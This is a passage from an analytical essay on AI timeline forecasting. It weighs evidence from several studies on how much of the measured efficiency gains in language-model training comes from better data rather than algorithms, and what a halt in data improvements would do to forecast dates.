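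The fixed dataset may be another reason. Hernandez and Brown's method excluded gains from better training data, whereas the threefold figure for language models can include them. If developers were improving their text every year, the estimate Cotra used would have left out that part of the trend, however accurately it measured algorithms. Nobody has shown how large this effect was, and image networks may have improved more slowly than language models for other reasons.

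*Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, apparently Crox's own account, gives slightly different growth rates: about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in Davidson's original. It moves full automation of the economy to around 2030. Alexander cites this date as support for the model with corrected growth rates, but the update also cut the training requirement from 10³⁶ to about 10³² effective FLOP, because current AI systems could already automate some AI research. At 12-fold growth a year, that cut alone brings the date forward by nearly four years.

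### How much of the gain is better data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters should separate AI progress into compute, algorithms and data. He points out that Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 but performs far better, and he attributes the improvement mostly to a larger dataset that is closer to the skills developers test. He also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell training data to AI developers, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

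The Qwen3 comparison can't isolate the effect of data quality, because Qwen3 also trained on 18 times as many tokens. As a better test, Millidge suggested training old and new architectures on old and new datasets with the same compute.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained the combinations with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They looked for the best split between parameters and tokens for each combination, so that a poor split in an older recipe would not count against it. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of loss because the models were trained on different text.

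Between 2019 and 2025, better data gave a 12-fold efficiency gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and better model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. This is the most direct evidence that data improvements account for much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. The 2019 dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. By 2025, developers could use a classifier to select the most useful text from a crawl of the whole web.

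The two gains don't multiply, however. Going from the 2019 recipe and text to the 2025 versions of both gave 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total, well short of the 44-fold product. Data's share therefore depends on the order of the changes:

- **Data first.** Better text gives a 12-fold gain, and the new recipe adds only about 1.25-fold.
- **Recipe first.** The new recipe gives a 3.7-fold gain, and better text adds about fourfold.

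On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about 90% of the total in the first case and half in the second. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But that analysis used one run per combination, and the total compute gain suggests that the two overlap.

The results also depend on the choice of test. The Pile, though newer, gave worse results than the 2019 collection, probably because its patents, legal opinions and scientific papers help little with these benchmarks. Patel and Han also expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have more capacity to learn from lower-quality text. Their training runs were at least 10,000 times smaller than GPT-3's, and they didn't test data written by models or experts.

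Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reach a different answer in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 by testing individual improvements at small scale. When they reversed the improvements one at a time, most made less than a twofold difference. The important exception was the switch from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind current language models. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one.

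They extrapolated this trend to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold:

| Source of the gain | Size | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with the 2020 rule for splitting compute | 352-fold | 72% |
| Changing to the 2022 rule | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Improvements that are the same at every scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |

Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments with different datasets, and their total excludes data selection. From other studies, they judged that better data gave at most about a threefold gain. They considered this estimate too uncertain to include, partly because one of those studies claimed a tenfold gain for its own dataset.

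The paper's total leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, but this isn't an estimate of data's contribution. An earlier version's total was 6,930-fold, which left a factor of only about three. The revised calculation roughly doubled the remainder without any new evidence about data. The extrapolation is also uncertain. If the difference between the LSTM and Transformer trends is 25% larger or smaller than estimated, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold, even with the curves fixed at a point inside the tested range.

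In a forum discussion of Millidge's post, one of the paper's coauthors said the team had not claimed that data made up the gap. The study measured loss on a fixed type of text, which has no simple relationship to performance on practical tasks. A dataset full of worked mathematics could greatly improve a model's test scores while barely changing its loss on ordinary web pages. This may explain some of the disagreement with Patel and Han, though they also covered different years.

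The change to the 2022 rule shows that the contribution of data is hard even to define. Gundlach and colleagues class the change as an algorithmic improvement, but it consists of training smaller models on more text. The size of the gain also depends on what developers were doing before. At GPT-3's compute, the paper's formula gives an 11-fold gain for a developer who had followed the 2020 rule exactly. OpenAI had trained a smaller model on more text than the 2020 rule recommended, so with the same constants the gain is only about threefold.

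These results only very loosely constrain how much data contributes to the Crox figures. A threefold gain over eleven years is about 1.1-fold a year, while Patel and Han's 12-fold gain over six years is about 1.5-fold a year. Better data would then account for 9% to 38% of a total efficiency gain of threefold a year, measured on a logarithmic scale. The true share could be higher, because neither figure includes the growth of model-written text or reinforcement learning tasks. It could be lower if filtering helps large models less.

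Even the 1.5-fold gain from data alone is higher than the 1.3-fold gain Cotra assumed for all efficiency improvements together. But in Patel and Han's small experiments, data and algorithms together accounted for only about half of a threefold yearly gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Patel and Han suggest that many algorithmic gains appear only in larger models, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer.

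### Whether a forecast needs a separate term for data

A forecaster could reply that none of this matters for predicting dates. If results have followed effective compute closely for years, the forecast depends only on that relationship continuing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model of this type, in which the length of tasks that AI can complete depends on training compute and algorithms, and algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments. Because all of these have grown at steady rates, the model implies that halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of task length.

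Steady rates can hide another input, though. Suppose results improve by a for each tenfold increase in compute and by b for each tenfold increase in useful data. If data grows as compute to the power k, a forecaster who tracks only compute will measure an improvement of a + bk for each tenfold increase in compute. The forecast works as long as k stays the same. If data stops growing, the improvement falls to a, and the forecaster could not have predicted the size of that fall from the earlier record.

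The track record of the biological anchors forecast partly supports the defence. Alexander argues that progress since 2020 has been smooth and measurable in effective compute, as Cotra expected, even though she misjudged the rate. But developers kept finding more and better text throughout that period, so the record doesn't show what happens when they can't.

How much a data shortage would delay the forecast depends on how much of the efficiency gain comes from data. The table starts from the retrospective's rates, in which physical compute grows 3.6-fold and efficiency threefold each year. It assumes improvements in data stop completely while everything else continues.

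| Yearly gain that came from better data | Growth in effective compute after it stops | Time for a 10,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8-fold | 3.9 years |
| 1.1-fold | 9.8-fold | 4.0 years |
| 1.5-fold | 7.2-fold | 4.7 years |
| 3-fold (all of it) | 3.6-fold | 7.2 years |

The delay is less than a year with the estimates from Gundlach's team and from Patel and Han. It would exceed three years if Millidge's argument applied to the entire gain, which is more than he claims. All four rows assume that developers have enough text for their larger training runs. If they don't, each additional FLOP also becomes less useful, and the delay grows.

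Data improvements could continue after the supply of new web text runs out. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such shortages would slow an acceleration in AI progress but probably not prevent it. Patel and Han report a related argument by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that automated researchers could improve data faster by testing many datasets and keeping whatever improves a model. However, most of the datasets Patel and Han studied were selected from the same web archive, and they expect diminishing returns from filtering a fixed supply.
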